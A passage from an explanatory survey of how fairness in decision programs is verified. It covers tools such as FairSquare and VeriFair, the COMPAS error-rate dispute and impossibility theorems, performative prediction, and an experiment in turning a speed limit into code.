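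One of the three population models treats all characteristics as independent, so sex has no connection with hours worked or education. Every program for which FairSquare reached a result under this model was fair, as expected. The other two models include connections between characteristics, and six programs that were fair under the independent model were unfair under at least one of these. Three of the six were decision trees, which sort people through a series of yes-or-no questions, and none of those questions was about sex. Deleting the protected field therefore does not guarantee equal rates, because other fields carry some of the same information.

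A small change can repair this. One of the altered programs, a tree, turns a woman's low-salary decision into a high-salary one with a probability of 15%. FairSquare proved the tree fair under all three population models, and its accuracy on the training data fell only from 79% to 76%. However, the altered tree treats a woman and a man with identical records differently, which some definitions of fairness forbid.

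Albarghouthi and colleagues also ran the problems with the comparison limited to "qualified" people, defined as those at least 18 years old. The software can handle a better definition, but someone has to supply a recorded field that really indicates who could do the job.

### Trading certainty for speed

FairSquare is slow because it analyses the program's internal workings. The largest neural network in its test had three inputs and two hidden units (intermediate calculating elements), and the tool could not settle any problem that involved it. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2019) presents VeriFair, a tool that instead draws applicants from the population model, runs the program on them and counts the decisions. It uses a mathematical inequality to limit how far the counted rates are likely to be from the true ones.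 This version of the inequality stays valid however often the tool checks the results, so VeriFair can keep sampling until the answer is clear.

With VeriFair, the result is no longer certain, but Bastani and colleagues set the chance of a wrong answer to at most one in ten billion, which few people would worry about. VeriFair finished all 39 problems, each in less than 200 seconds. FairSquare timed out on four of them, and the two tools agreed on the other 35.

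The error rate of one in ten billion covers only bad luck in the sampling. It does not include the chance that the population model is wrong. Nobody has calculated that chance, but it is likely to be far greater. An employer who reads the error rate as the chance that the tool discriminates would be badly misled.

VeriFair can also handle much larger programs, because it only has to run them. Bastani and colleagues used it to test whether a network that recognises sketches of dogs does so nearly as often for sketches from other countries as for those from the United States. A second network, trained on people's drawings, served as the population model and generated the sketches. Together the two networks had about 16 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. To pass, the classifier's recognition rate for foreign sketches had to be at least 0.85 times its rate for American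 ones. VeriFair took about ten minutes to find that the classifier failed, and the true ratio was about 0.59. This result is about generated sketches, and it applies to people's drawings only as far as the generated sketches resemble them.

Sampling can take very long when a program barely passes or barely fails. At a lower confidence level, the sketch problem took five minutes with a threshold of 0.85 and 84 hours with a threshold of 0.60. At 0.59, almost exactly the true ratio, VeriFair had produced no answer after 96 hours. FairSquare would also fail to reach an answer there. This seems a minor weakness in practice, since a regulator would learn that the program is very close to the threshold.

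A more important limit is that the result depends on which fairness property is checked. Bastani and colleagues took the largest decision tree from the FairSquare problems, under the most detailed population model, and found it unfair when they compared men's and women's rates. They then tested it for path-specific causal fairness, which forbids sex from influencing the decision directly but allows it to have an influence through characteristics that someone considers relevant. When they allowed influence through years of education, VeriFair found the same tree fair for the same population. The verdict therefore depended on the choice to treat education as legitimate, and theorems about conflicting fairness criteria show that better software cannot always remove such choices.

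### Properties of single records

Selection rates are averages, so they depend on who applies. Other properties concern one record at a time and need no population model. In the verification literature, individual fairness usually has a narrow meaning, which Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, write roughly as

f(x, s₁) = f(x, s₂) for all x, s₁ and s₂

Here f is the program, s is the protected characteristic and x is everything else in the record. The decision must stay the same if only the sex or race field changes. A proof of this covers every record in the permitted range, including records of people unlike anyone in the training data.

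The three decision trees that FairSquare proved unfair would certainly satisfy this definition of fairness, because they never read sex and so their output cannot change with it. The definition also counts two people as similar only if their records match in every field except sex. If women in some occupation have more gaps in their employment, a program can penalise those gaps by any amount and still satisfy the definition.

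Robustness is a related property. A classifier is robust at a record x if its decision stays the same for every record within a small distance ε of x. In a hospital, a robustness proof could show that an error of two points in a blood pressure reading would not change whether a patient gets extra care. The proof would not show that the decision is right, because a program can make the same wrong decision for a patient and all similar patients.

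Robustness also cannot hold everywhere. Suppose a welfare program had to give the same decision to any two claims whose monthly incomes differ by at most 10 euros. Claims with incomes of 0 and 10 euros would get the same decision, as would claims with 10 and 20, and so on up to 5,000, so the program could never take income into account. Benefit rules often have an income limit, and near it a small difference is supposed to matter. Engineers therefore prove robustness within a chosen distance of chosen records, and someone has to pick records and distances that make sense under the rules.

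### How a verifier bounds a network

A small network in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how such proofs work. Its two inputs are a protected characteristic a, between 0 and 8, and another characteristic b, between −1 and 1. The first layer computes a + 6b and a − 6b, then replaces any negative result with zero using a standard element called a ReLU. The output is 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the two values after this replacement. The network accepts an applicant when the output is at least zero.

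For an applicant with a = 4 and b = 0, the output is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the network accepts the applicant. If only the protected characteristic, a, changes to 8, the output is 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6, and the network rejects the applicant. These two records are a counterexample, which proves that the network is not individually fair.

A proof of fairness must cover all possible inputs, so a common method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Both a + 6b and a − 6b lie between −6 and 14, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 14, and the output lies between 1 − 2.8 = −1.8 and 1. This range contains every possible output but is too wide, since the true minimum is −0.6. The output never reaches −1.8 because h₁ is 14 only when b is 1 and h₂ is 14 only when b is −1.

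The extra width can prevent a proof. If the output were 2 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂, its true values would lie between 0.4 and 2, and the network would accept everyone. The range method would give −0.8 to 2 and could not rule out a rejection. A verifier of this kind may fail to certify a fair network, although it never certifies an unfair one. In that case it returns "undecided", which a buyer should read as neither a pass nor a fail.

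### Why exact answers are expensive

Engineers can get exact answers by splitting the problem into cases. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, and once it is fixed which of the two each ReLU does, the network is a sum that ordinary algebra can handle. But the number of cases can double with every ReLU. The networks that Zhang and Sun trained for their main tests have 124 hidden units, which gives up to 2¹²⁴ cases, or about 2 followed by 37 zeros. Good tools rule out most cases without checking them one by one. Still, the exact problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which means no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

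Exact group fairness is harder still to verify, because a tool has to measure how much of the population falls on each side of the decision, whereas a single bad input is enough to refute individual fairness or robustness. Albarghouthi and colleagues noted in a 2016 paper that computing a volume exactly is #P-hard even for a simple shape with flat sides and no dents. Problems in this class require counting all solutions, which is generally thought to be harder than finding one. VeriFair avoids the difficulty by using sampling to get an approximate answer. Sampling would not work for robustness, because a dangerous input can be so rare that no sample contains it.

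Zhang and Sun report results for Fairify, a tool that checks individual fairness. Its developers ran it on 25 classifiers from three common tasks. It found 19 unfair, could not decide about the other six, and proved none fair. Zhang and Sun give more detail on one classifier trained for the census task. Fairify divides the task's possible inputs into 16,000 parts. After almost three hours, it had examined 21 of them, finding discrimination in 15 and reaching no decision in six.

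The 19 failures are useful because each comes from an actual violation that the developers could study. But no buyer could have obtained a certificate for any of these 25 classifiers, even though they were small networks for tabular data. Language models have billions of parameters, which is one reason Omohundro prefers to verify a gate around them.

Simple programs mostly avoid this problem. FairSquare proved or disproved the fairness of every decision tree in its original test, including one with 44 decision points. That tree was also more accurate on the training data than any of the neural networks tested. A welfare office that wants a proof of fairness may therefore do better to buy a simpler model than a more powerful verifier.

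### Building fairness in

Zhang and Sun try to avoid verifying the trained network. They start with an untrained network that is provably fair, then train it in a way that should keep it fair. Finding a fair starting network is easy, because a network that gives everyone the same answer is individually fair, just as the coin-tossing recruiter was fair between groups. Zhang and Sun use networks with very small random weights, and Fairify proved all six of their starting networks fair, taking between 2 and 38 minutes for each.

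During training, the network adjusts its parameters after each batch of examples. Zhang and Sun randomly replace the protected characteristic in some examples with another value, so that the adjustments this characteristic causes should cancel out. They borrow the idea from randomised response, a survey technique that protects people who answer sensitive questions by adding randomness to their answers. Their central theorem is that, under certain conditions, the adjusted network "is expected to be individually fair".

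The cancellation holds only on average over the random replacements, and the proof also assumes that the adjustments are small. A training run uses a finite number of examples, so some influence of the protected characteristic could remain. Zhang and Sun show that larger samples make large deviations unlikely, and they regard the trained networks as proved fair. That seems too strong, because they verified the networks only before training. After training, they tested the networks by changing the protected characteristic in the test records and counting how many decisions changed.

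An ordinary network that predicted which law students would pass the bar exam changed its prediction for 74% of test records when the gender field changed. The new method reduced this to zero, and accuracy fell only from 84.41% to 84.40%. On Compas, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, accuracy fell more, from 72.5% to 67.8%. Training took about 2% longer than usual, and the method also ran on a network with about 8.4 million parameters. This is good evidence that developers can remove direct reliance on a protected field with little extra training time and sometimes almost no loss of accuracy, though it comes from tests rather than a proof.

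### Repairing a network that discriminates

Ma and colleagues start instead with a trained network that is known to discriminate. Their tool, ProF, takes a list of records on which the network discriminates. For each record, it defines the set of all similar records, in which the protected characteristic can take any value and other characteristics may differ slightly. It first retrains the earlier layers so that similar records produce similar intermediate results. Then it searches for the smallest change to the last layer that puts all possible outputs for each set on the same side of zero.

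In the small network above, a simple version of the method changes the two weights in the last layer from −0.1 to about −0.036. With these weights, the output would be about zero (1 − 0.036 × 28) even if h₁ and h₂ were both 14, so the network accepts everyone in the set. Because h₁ and h₂ can never both be 14, changing the weights to −0.0625 would have been enough. Ma and colleagues therefore use more precise bounds that account for how h₁ and h₂ depend on each other, which lets them alter the network less.

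The proof covers only the sets around the listed records. Ma and colleagues measured the wider effect and found that fairness improved on average by 95.93% on the full datasets and 93.16% over the entire input space, compared with about 71% and 73% for the best earlier methods. A vendor could easily quote these figures next to the word "provable", but they are measurements, and some unfair decisions remain.

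The repair also does not establish which decision the similar people should all get. The network meets the condition whether it accepts or rejects everyone in a set, and the last step picks whichever outcome needs the smaller change to the parameters. Suppose a welfare program approves a claim from a married person and refuses an identical one from a single person. The repaired program may refuse both. An official who knows the benefit rules would ask which of the two original decisions was wrong, and would have to add the answer to the specification.

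### What outsiders can do with the results

Other people can check a proof from FairSquare, which gives it a practical advantage over a vendor's assurance. According to the 2016 paper, the boxes serve as a certificate. An outsider can confirm that each box lies in the right region and add up the weights, without trusting FairSquare or repeating its search. A court or regulator could give this task to an expert independent of the vendor.

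Albarghouthi and colleagues also imagine a government agency publishing a population model, based on census data, for example, against which every organisation would have to test its decision programs. This would prevent vendors from choosing assumptions that suit them. It would also let critics rerun the test with a different gap between the groups, as in the table above. But an employer's applicants differ from the residents a census counts, so the agency would need several models, or employers would have to show that the official one fits their applicants.

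FairSquare needs the program's code, which many vendors keep secret. An auditor could use VeriFair without the code, by submitting records and observing the decisions. Bastani and colleagues add that VeriFair doesn't need a population model if it runs on real applicants as they arrive. It would then detect unfairness in the population that matters, but only after the program had made decisions about some of those applicants.

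A counterexample to individual fairness may be the most useful product of this work for someone who has been refused. It consists of two records that differ only in, say, the sex field but get opposite decisions, and a tribunal can understand it without statistics. Group results are harder to present. The 2016 paper concedes that it may be difficult to explain why a program accepts 40% of one group and 70% of another. An employer might object that a counterexample describes a person who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of experience. Engineers can exclude impossible records before the search starts, but they need someone who knows the applicants to tell them which records are impossible.

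## Theorems on conflicting fairness criteria and on predictions that change behaviour

Somebody must choose a fairness property before a tool can verify it. In 2016 and 2017, several groups of researchers proved that, except in unusual cases, no software can satisfy every reasonable fairness property at once, so a court can rarely avoid the choice by demanding them all. The researchers were responding to a public dispute about COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to score how likely defendants are to reoffend.

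### The COMPAS dispute

The dispute began in 2016 with an investigation of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, which uses them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how reporters at the non-profit newsroom matched the scores with court and jail records. They counted people as reoffenders if the police arrested them for a new offence within two years. The scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated a score of 5 or higher as a flag because, according to the vendor's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones.

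| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flags that were correct | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be flagged as higher risk as white defendants who did not reoffend. The vendor, Northpointe, replied that flags were about equally accurate for both groups, since about six in ten flagged defendants of either race reoffended. Other critics of the investigation added that defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates regardless of race.

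Both sides calculated correctly but chose different rates, and each rate matters to different people, as in the welfare office's table. Some critics thought a score of 5 was too low to flag a defendant, but Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, still found a large gap in false positive rates when she counted only scores of 8 and above. The gap also remained among defendants with few earlier offences.

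She calculated the effect of the gap under a simple sentencing rule that gives flagged people a longer penalty. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between the groups equals the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag added 60 days in jail, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about 13 days more on average than their white counterparts (60 × 0.214).

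The data contained a mistake that neither side noticed at the time. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had required two years of follow-up for people who did not reoffend but not for those who did. As a result, they kept over 40% too many reoffenders and calculated an overall reoffending rate of 45.1% instead of 36.2%. The extra reoffenders enlarge the first two rows of the table together, so they change the share of correct flags but, as Barenstein reports, have little effect on the false positive rate or the share of reoffenders missed. ProPublica's main finding still holds after the correction, but the true share of correct flags is probably below six in ten.

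### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova showed that the gap was not limited to COMPAS. Her argument links each group's base rate, p, and false positive rate, FPR, to its positive predictive value, PPV, and false negative rate, FNR. PPV is the share of flags that are correct, or one minus the false discovery rate. FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the program misses.

Suppose the program scores N people. Np of them reoffend, and the program flags Np(1 − FNR) of those. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is Np(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the N(1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives

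FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a program has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags (60% of them) | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong flags (two for every three correct) | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
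| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

Because the program treats the groups identically on two measures, the third follows by arithmetic. The group with the higher base rate has more correct flags and therefore more wrong ones, but fewer innocent people, so a larger share of them is wrongly flagged. Better code cannot change this, because the formula applies to any table of this kind, whether a program or a human judge filled it in.

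The formula allows exceptions. If the base rates are equal, the false positive rates are equal too. They are also equal if the program's flags are always correct, because the false positive rate is then zero in every group. Such a program may still miss many reoffenders, as long as it misses the same share in each group.

In the Broward data, the reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. According to Chouldechova, a court in this position can let the groups differ in the share of reoffenders missed, the false positive rate or the share of flagged defendants who reoffend. For example, if the court kept the last of these at the white figure of 59% for Black defendants and equalised false positive rates, the program would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend, up from 28%.

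### The theorem about scores

A court might avoid flags altogether and give judges a probability for each defendant. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the conflict remains. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among the members of each group who get a given score, the share who reoffend equals that score. Of the women with a score of 0.3, 30% reoffend, and so do 30% of the men with that score.
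- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold together in only two cases. One is perfect prediction, in which the recorded facts about each person determine whether that person will reoffend. The other is equal base rates, in which a program can always meet the conditions by giving everyone the same score, although a judge could not use that score to tell who is riskier.

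The proof takes a few lines. Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

(1 − p)x + py = p

for each group. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, this gives 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 and 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3. The first equation means that y = 1 − x. Putting this into the second leaves 0.4x = 0, so x is 0 and y is 1. Everyone who will not reoffend must have a score of 0 and everyone who will must have a score of 1, which is perfect prediction.

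Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the program already has the true probability for every combination of recorded facts, so more records of the same kind would not remove the conflict. They prove that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. They stress that the result also applies to human decision-makers. A judge working without software will produce unequal rates of some kind too, so the theorem is not a reason to prefer a judge to COMPAS.

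Employers often care about equal selection rates, as in the four-fifths rule, and this adds further conflicts. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) compares three notions of fairness: the same distribution of scores in each group, the same distribution in each group among people with the same outcome, and scores that mean the same in each group. When base rates differ, only a perfect or useless score can satisfy two of them. For example, a score that meets the first two must be unrelated to the outcome, like the coin-tossing recruiter's decisions.

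Their main theorem concerns longer lists of criteria. If two groups' data differ in any way, then for any finite list of criteria that a program meets, there is another criterion that it fails, even when base rates are equal. For example, among the 400 applicants described earlier, the tool selected men and women at the same rate, but the Black men it selected made up 30% of all the men, while the Black women it selected made up 20% of all the women.

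This result is weaker than it sounds, because "criterion" here covers any measurable average that differs between the groups, and many such differences would not trouble anyone. The theorem still gives a regulator good reason to distrust a certificate that calls a program fair without naming the criteria it passed. Matsui Smola and Smola also show that well-chosen additions to a checklist reduce the worst difference that can remain, so longer lists have some value.

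### What the theorems leave open

The formula shows that improving a program on one fairness measure does not always make it worse on another. Suppose that better data raise the share of flags that are correct from 0.6 to 0.8 in both example groups, while the program still misses 40% of reoffenders. The false positive rates fall from 40% and 17% to 15% and 6%, so innocent people in both groups are better off, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 23 percentage points to 9. The conflict forces a trade-off only once a program makes full use of the available information, and nobody should assume that a product on sale does so.

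Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, make this exact for scores that are calibrated over the whole population. They add up how far a score departs from calibration within groups and from the two balance conditions, giving more weight to places where both groups are well represented. For yes-or-no outcomes, the total always equals

(mean squared error) × (group's share of positive cases − group's share of negative cases)

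The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is coded as 1 or 0. If two groups of equal size have base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the first makes up 62.5% of the people who reoffend and 41.7% of those who do not, a difference of 0.208. Multiplying this difference by a mean squared error of 0.20 gives a total unfairness of about 0.042, so halving the error halves the total. A change that does not affect accuracy can only move unfairness from one measure to another. In tests on standard datasets, Elzayn and Goldin found that many fairness interventions largely did this, and that those that lowered accuracy tended to increase total unfairness.

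Departures in opposite directions cancel in this sum, so the total can be small even when both departures are large. Accuracy is also measured against recorded outcomes, which may be unjust. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, give the example of American lenders who refused loans to qualified Black applicants and marked them as likely defaulters. A model that reproduces those labels scores well on accuracy and repeats the injustice. Cooper and Abrams argue that researchers choose to treat fairness and accuracy as conflicting goals, and so overlook cases in which the accurate decision is also the fair one.

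Another reply is that nobody needs exact equality. For a rough check using the Broward table, suppose that COMPAS had the same error rates for both races, equal to its overall figures of 32% for false positives and 37% for missed reoffenders. About 67% of flags on Black defendants would then be correct, against 56% for white defendants. Some people would accept that 11-point difference in return for equal error rates. Chouldechova found that letting the shares of correct flags differ by even 5 points gives the court many more combinations of error rates to choose from. Elzayn and Goldin report that Bell and colleagues, who studied the question on real data in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), found that allowing small violations often makes it possible to meet several criteria together, and more so when the model predicts well.

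This does not contradict the approximate theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, which rules out arbitrarily small gaps when base rates differ but not moderate ones. Somebody still has to decide what counts as moderate. Setting a different cut-off for each race can equalise error rates, but a detained defendant could then object that the same score would have meant release for someone of another race.

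The demands can also apply at different stages. Elzayn and Goldin cite work by Reich and Vijaykumar, who showed that a calibrated score can sometimes feed a yes-or-no rule with equal error rates. A judge would then see calibrated probabilities, along with recommendations that have the same rates of misses and false alarms in each group. The people flagged would still have a different level of risk in each group, as Chouldechova's formula implies.

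### Reasons for choosing one criterion

The impossibility result is less worrying because there can be good reasons to prefer one criterion to another. The criteria serve different moral aims, and some aims fit a given decision better than others. Kleinberg and colleagues defend calibration by arguing that without it, a score means different things for two groups, and officials who know this have an incentive to treat people with equal scores differently. They defend balance by arguing that people who do not reoffend have done nothing to deserve a higher score than others who do not reoffend.

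Which error rate to equalise across groups depends heavily on what the office does with a flag. If a flag leads to detention, the serious wrong is detaining someone who would have been harmless, so a court has reason to put equal false positive rates first. But Chouldechova notes that some tools direct help to people at high risk. If a flag leads to an offer of drug treatment, the people wronged are those who needed treatment and were not offered it, which favours equal rates of missed cases. Amsterdam had to make such a choice for a model that selected welfare applications for investigation.

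Cooper and Abrams find the incompatibility unsurprising, since people in a pluralistic society hold different ideas of fairness. Choosing a definition of fairness also involves more than comparing error rates. *Fairness Across Fields* compared 45 papers from software engineering with 25 from the human sciences. All 45 engineering papers defined fairness as the absence of discrimination in how results are distributed, while the others paid more attention to historical inequality and power. A city that picked the best error rate and considered the question of fairness settled would fall into the formalism trap.

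The base rates need the same scrutiny, because they count arrests. In the FBI statistics that Chouldechova cites, the police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many offenders never appear in the data. Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch three quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other. The recorded base rates are then 30% and 20%. Because the theorems apply to these recorded rates, a court might accept unequal error rates as unavoidable even though both groups reoffend at the same rate, and it could not discover the mistake from the records alone.

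### Predictions that change what they predict

So far this section has treated base rates as fixed, but a prediction can change them. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it predicts that the applicant may default. The higher payments make default more likely. The bank fitted its model to borrowers who paid other rates, so the model is wrong about the people it now affects.

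Organisations usually respond by retraining the model on the latest data. Suppose a welfare office predicts the percentage of claims that will be found to contain an overpayment and hires inspectors accordingly. More inspectors find more overpayments, so next year's recorded rate is 10 plus half the prediction. The office starts with a prediction of 0 and each year replaces it with the rate it has just recorded.

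| Year | Prediction | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 15% |
| 3 | 15% | 17.5% |
| 4 | 17.5% | 18.75% |
| Eventually | 20% | 20% |

When the office predicts 20%, the recorded rate is also 20%, so retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning it is the best model for the data its own use produces. An auditor who compared predictions with records would find no error, even though using the model has doubled the recorded rate from the 10% it would be if the office predicted 0.

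Feedback in the opposite direction can lead to the same prediction. Suppose the office replaces inspectors with advice letters that help claimants correct their forms, and next year's rate is 30% minus half the prediction. Starting from a prediction of 0%, retraining gives 30%, 15%, 22.5% and 18.75%, and again approaches 20%. The model has now lowered the rate from 30% to 20%. In both offices the 20% prediction matches the recorded rate, so accuracy after deployment cannot show whether the system found more errors or prevented some. To find out, the office would have to try a different policy somewhere and compare the results.

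Retraining settles in these examples because a one-point change in the prediction moves the recorded rate by only half a point, so the distance to 20 halves each year. If the rate were 10 plus 1.2 times the prediction, the sequence would run 10, 22, 36.4 and keep rising until it reached some outside limit, such as the number of claims.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. They write θ for the model's adjustable numbers and D(θ) for the distribution of people and outcomes that follows from using the model. They call D ε-sensitive if

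distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ′

for every pair of models. In the welfare office, ε is one half. Retraining converges to a stable model if ε is small enough and the measure of prediction error meets two conditions. It must change smoothly, and it must curve upwards everywhere like a bowl, a property that mathematicians call strong convexity. The remaining distance then shrinks by at least a fixed proportion in each round. If any one of these assumptions fails, retraining may never settle.

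The general theorem is about a mathematical map from each model to the population that results from using it, and an office does not know this map. It could estimate the sensitivity, which is how much the population changes when the model changes, by altering the model slightly and observing the result, but that would mean experimenting on claimants. Any claim about the sensitivity is therefore another domain assumption in Zave and Jackson's sense, and whether it is true depends on claimants, inspectors and the economy.

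### Stable, accurate and good

A stable model does not always have the smallest error once the effects of its predictions are taken into account. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the prediction. In one version, that chance is 70% plus a tenth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. The stable prediction is 72.2%, because the chance of heads is then 72.2% too. Predicting 75% gives a slightly lower average squared error, although the chance of heads is then only 72.5%. The exaggerated prediction moves the chance further from 50%, which makes the tosses easier to predict.

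If the coin stands for a borrower and heads for default, the model has reduced its error by making more borrowers default. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable models are close to those with the smallest error, under conditions much like those for convergence. This is reassuring for a bank that wants good forecasts, but neither kind of model is necessarily good for borrowers, because prediction error does not measure how many of them default.

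Later researchers have extended the convergence results to cases where several decision-makers retrain at once, effects build up over time, or people lose trust in a model after wrong predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review these extensions in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023). The results still need assumptions about how smoothly the population responds. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that learning programs with low regret also reach performative stability, under weaker requirements than earlier proofs. Regret is a standard measure of how much worse a program has done over time than the best single model would have done in hindsight.

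For the welfare office with inspectors, these advances make it more certain that the prediction will reach 20%. Whether the office should want 20% still depends on whether the extra overpayments are real, how much the inspections harm honest claimants, and whether the advice letters would have worked better.

### People who respond to the rule

Some feedback comes from people who learn how a program decides and change what it observes, which researchers call strategic classification. Perdomo and colleagues treat it as a special case of performative prediction and gave the first proof that retraining can cope with it under suitable conditions. They tested the idea on a real dataset but simulated people's reactions. Podimata's survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains that most work on such incentives starts from what people want and how hard it is for them to change, whereas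 performative prediction assumes only that the population responds smoothly.

Fairness depends partly on what it costs people to change their behaviour. Suppose an employer interviews applicants who score at least 70 on a test, and a 300-euro course adds 10 points without making anyone better at the job. Applicants with 60 points who can afford the course now get interviews. The employer notices that interviewees have become weaker and raises the cut-off to 80. An applicant with 75 points who can't afford the course then loses the interview they would have got under the old rule. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) cites several studies of this problem, including work by Milli and colleagues on how defences against manipulation can burden some groups more than others.

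People may also respond by actually improving. If the test measured typing speed and the course taught typing, both sides would gain, and the employer would benefit from publishing the rule. Penn and Patty cite Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), who found that openness can help decision-makers when the actions that raise a score also improve the outcome. In either case, an engineer can verify that the program applies the cut-off correctly, but only someone who knows the job can tell whether the course teaches anything useful.

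A fairness rule can have later effects, which Liu and colleagues called "delayed impact" in a 2018 study of lending. Suppose, with invented numbers, that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. Borrowers with an 80% chance of repaying gain 20 points on average (0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100), while those with a 60% chance lose 10. A bank that equalises approval rates by lending to more people with a 60% chance satisfies the rule on the day of the decision but leaves the group it meant to help with lower scores a few years later. If the bank had previously refused many people who would almost certainly repay, the same rule would raise the group's scores.

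### Records that confirm the prediction

Predictive policing, in which police use recorded crime to decide where to patrol, can create a feedback loop even if residents do not react. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, each patrol records five crimes a week, and no crime enters the records in any other way. The police happen to start with six patrols in the first district and four in the second, so they record 30 crimes and 20. If they divide next week's ten patrols in proportion to these records, they again send six and four. A model that predicts 30 and 20 recorded crimes is therefore right every week, even though the districts have the same amount of crime.

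A stricter rule makes the feedback loop worse. If the police send all ten patrols to the district with more recorded crime, they record 50 crimes there and none in the other district, so they have no information that could correct the mistake.

An analyst who knows where the patrols went can correct the error in this example. Each patrol records five crimes in both districts, so dividing the records by the number of patrols shows that crime is equal. Reports from residents would help too, if people in both districts are equally willing to call the police. But the analyst cannot correct the error when one district gets no patrols, because zero divided by zero is undefined. Somebody must decide to send a few patrols where the model expects little crime, and accept that they may find less there. A welfare office that investigates only flagged claims has the same problem. It could estimate its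 true base rate by also checking a random sample of claims, though this would burden the honest claimants in the sample.

The direction of the effect is uncertain. Perdomo and colleagues mention that extra patrols may deter crime, in which case a successful prediction would look too high afterwards. Both effects can occur at once, and a police force could not separate them using its crime totals.

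### Changing behaviour to escape the impossibility

The fairness conflicts arise from unequal base rates, so an institution that can change behaviour might remove the conflicts by making those rates equal. Penn and Patty show how this could work when people choose whether to comply with a rule and care about the penalty. The institution first adds randomness to its decisions so that both groups have the same error rates. It then adjusts the penalty for each group until equal shares of both comply. With equal base rates and equal error rates, the two groups' tables have the same proportions, so the share of flags that are correct is also equal.

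This creates a different kind of inequality. If compliance is harder for one group, the institution may have to fine its members 150 euros when they are flagged and everyone else 100. Penn and Patty compare this with fines that rise with income, which some people consider fairer than flat ones. A fine that depends on race would be far harder to defend. They find that equal penalties are compatible with all the statistical requirements in a broad set of circumstances, but a given institution may not be in one of them.

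Their method also works only where people can respond to incentives. A harsher penalty, for example, will not get a defendant to a hearing if no bus runs early enough. Most models of strategic classification assume that people change how they appear but not what they do. In those models, base rates stay the same and the conflict between fairness criteria returns.

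## Tests of turning rules into formal specifications

Every tool and theorem discussed so far starts from a property that somebody had already written as a formula. FairSquare's developers, for example, chose a hiring ratio and a threshold of 0.9. Courts and welfare offices start from statutes, guidance and habits, which somebody has to turn into a specification before an engineer can prove anything. Researchers have tested how well people and language models do this, and even a speed limit turned out to be difficult to formalize.

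### Fifty-two programmers and one speed limit

Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues chose speeding for their experiment in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013) because the rule seems to need no interpretation. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* explains that 52 programmers, working separately, each wrote a program that read the speeds from an hour-long commute, counted the violations and issued mock tickets. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the U.S. military academy, and had two weeks. The speeds came from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius, and a second dataset gave the speed limits.

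The researchers divided the students into three groups. They told one to implement the letter of the law and another its intent. The third group worked from a detailed specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked, and the researchers also explained it aloud.

Beyer (2023) reports in *Can We Harness AI?* that, for the same 66-minute drive, the "letter" group issued 498 tickets and the "intent" group issued one. The driver had rarely exceeded the speed limit, and never by more than 10 miles per hour.

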